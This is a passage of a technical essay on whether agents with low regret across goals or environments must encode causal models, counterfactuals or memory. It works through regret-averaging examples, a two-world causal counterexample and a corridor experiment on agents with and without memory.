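| X = 0, Z = 1 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average regret is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004. The agent is right 84.65% of the time and the best agent 85.05%, and a thousand tests would not reliably detect the difference. An observer who treated 0.004 as a bound on regret under every shift would conclude that Z has almost no effect on Y, although Z changes the probability of Y by 0.8 when X = 1.

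An average regret of δ̄ allows regret as high as δ̄/w on shifts that make up a share w of the tests. To keep the regret in the third row below 0.1, the tester would need an average below 0.0005. Guarantees for randomly drawn environments have the same gap because they also exclude a small share of environments. If the tester gave the four shifts equal weight, the agent's average regret would be 0.2, and its ignorance would be obvious. But to design that test, the tester would need to know that Z is worth varying.

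A finite list of shifts can in principle replace the continuum if it covers every mechanism. Nayebi proves a second relevant result, in which an agent chooses between winning if some event happens and winning with a known probability λ. From one such bet, we learn only whether the event's probability is above or below λ. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For K = 20 and δ̄ = 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.05.

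Nayebi states this result for agents that see only part of the state, but the argument treats one probability at a time, so it also applies to the probability of Y when X is set to 1. A causal model of N yes/no variables without hidden common causes has at most N·2^(N−1) such probabilities, one for each variable and each setting of the others. At 20 bets per probability, two variables require 80 bets and ten require 102,400.

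Such a list has two limitations. The tester must be able to make the agent bet on any variable, whereas Richens and Everitt used a single fixed utility. And with ten variables, each probability has a weight of only 1/5,120, so an agent could be entirely wrong about one and still have an average regret below 0.0002.

### What one environment leaves open

The goal-based theorems recover the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. Nayebi points out that this is causal knowledge if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, because it predicts what happens when the agent acts. It does not generally determine how the variables inside a state affect one another.

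Suppose the state consists of two binary variables, X and Y, and the agent has two actions, "link" and "lever". In world A, "link" makes X a fair coin toss and then makes Y equal to X with probability 0.9. In world B, "link" makes Y a fair coin toss and then makes X equal to Y with probability 0.9. In both worlds, "lever" sets Y to 1 with probability 0.7 and makes X an independent fair coin toss.

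In both worlds, "Link" gives X = Y = 1 with probability 0.45, X = Y = 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed outcomes with probability 0.05. All the transition probabilities are therefore the same, and so is the best policy for every goal, however long. An agent could be optimal for all these goals without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

Now let a shift hold X at 1, and let the goal be Y = 1 at the next step. In world A, "link" succeeds with probability 0.9 and "lever" with probability 0.7. In world B, holding X fixed has no effect on Y, so "link" succeeds with probability 0.5 and "lever" still succeeds with probability 0.7. An agent that picks the same action in both worlds has a regret of 0.2 in one of them. Observing a second environment in which X stays at 1 would be enough to distinguish the worlds, but adding more goals in the original environment would not, however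 many were added. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

This depends on which actions the agent has. If it also had an action that set X to 1 and left the rest of the mechanism unchanged, the transition probabilities for that action would differ between worlds A and B, and goals alone would reveal the direction. Actions are interventions, so a single environment with enough of them can contain the variation that a passive learner would need several environments to get.

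Even exactly correct transition probabilities do not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi's example has one fair coin toss U and an action that is 0 or 1. In one model the next state is U whatever the action, and in the other it is U if the action is 0 and the opposite of U if the action is 1. In both models, each action leads to state 1 half the time.

Suppose the agent takes action 0 and the next state is 1, so U was 1. If the agent had taken action 1 instead, the next state would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two models, because nobody can take both actions on the same toss. This problem doesn't arise in an environment without chance, where the transition probabilities already give the outcome of every action. Montagna and Locatello do recover counterfactuals from three environments, but they assume that the possible noise values form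 a connected set, which excludes cases like this coin toss.

### Agents that have to work out where they are

Richens and Everitt's agent knows which shift has occurred, and the goal-based agents face only one environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in, so it has to infer this from what it has seen and done.

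Suppose that two environments require different actions in the same state. An agent that acts on the state alone will choose wrongly in one of them, so an agent that succeeds in both must have different memory in each when it reaches that state. Yamin and colleagues derive a bound from this. Let g be the value lost by taking a wrong action in that state, ρ the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches it, T the latest time it does so, and d the discount factor per step. If the agent's regret is less than half of ρ·d^T·g for every goal in every environment, its memory must differ between the two environments. With ρ = 1, d = 0.99, T = 10 and g = 0.5, the regret limit is 0.23. If the regret is 0.05, the two distributions of memory states differ by at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

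This requirement again applies to every environment. Nayebi proves a version for averages, using pairs of histories that end in the same observation but have opposite right bets. If the right bet wins at least 75% of the time in each history, and the agent's memory merges the two histories in 10% of the tests, its average regret is at least 3.3%. When such pairs are rare in the tests, an agent can confuse the two histories with almost no increase in its average regret, as with Z in the example above.

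Yamin and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a small game in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether to reach the upper or lower end, but in half the games the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. They trained eight agents of each type.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Sees its last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 |
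| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, and knows whether the controls are swapped | 0.78 |

On an agent's first visit to the fork, a simple classifier applied to its internal state could not detect whether the controls were swapped. After the agent had tried an arm and returned, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for agents without it.

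The agents without memory scored 0.19, which is largely a failure of training, because picking an arm at random would succeed half the time. Yamin and colleagues say that their theorem predicts this poor result, but the theorem implies only that such agents can't be near-optimal. Recurrent networks that knew whether the controls were swapped still reached only 0.78, so training problems probably also explain much of the other recurrent networks' shortfall.

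The theorem also does not strictly apply to this game. It measures regret against the best policy for each environment, and that policy passes the fork only once. On a first visit no agent has any evidence about the controls, so its memory is the same in both environments, and the theorem implies that no agent can keep its regret within the required margin in both. The agents with memory did well by trying an arm and correcting themselves, which takes a few extra steps. The theorem applies when the agent gets the evidence before it has to decide.
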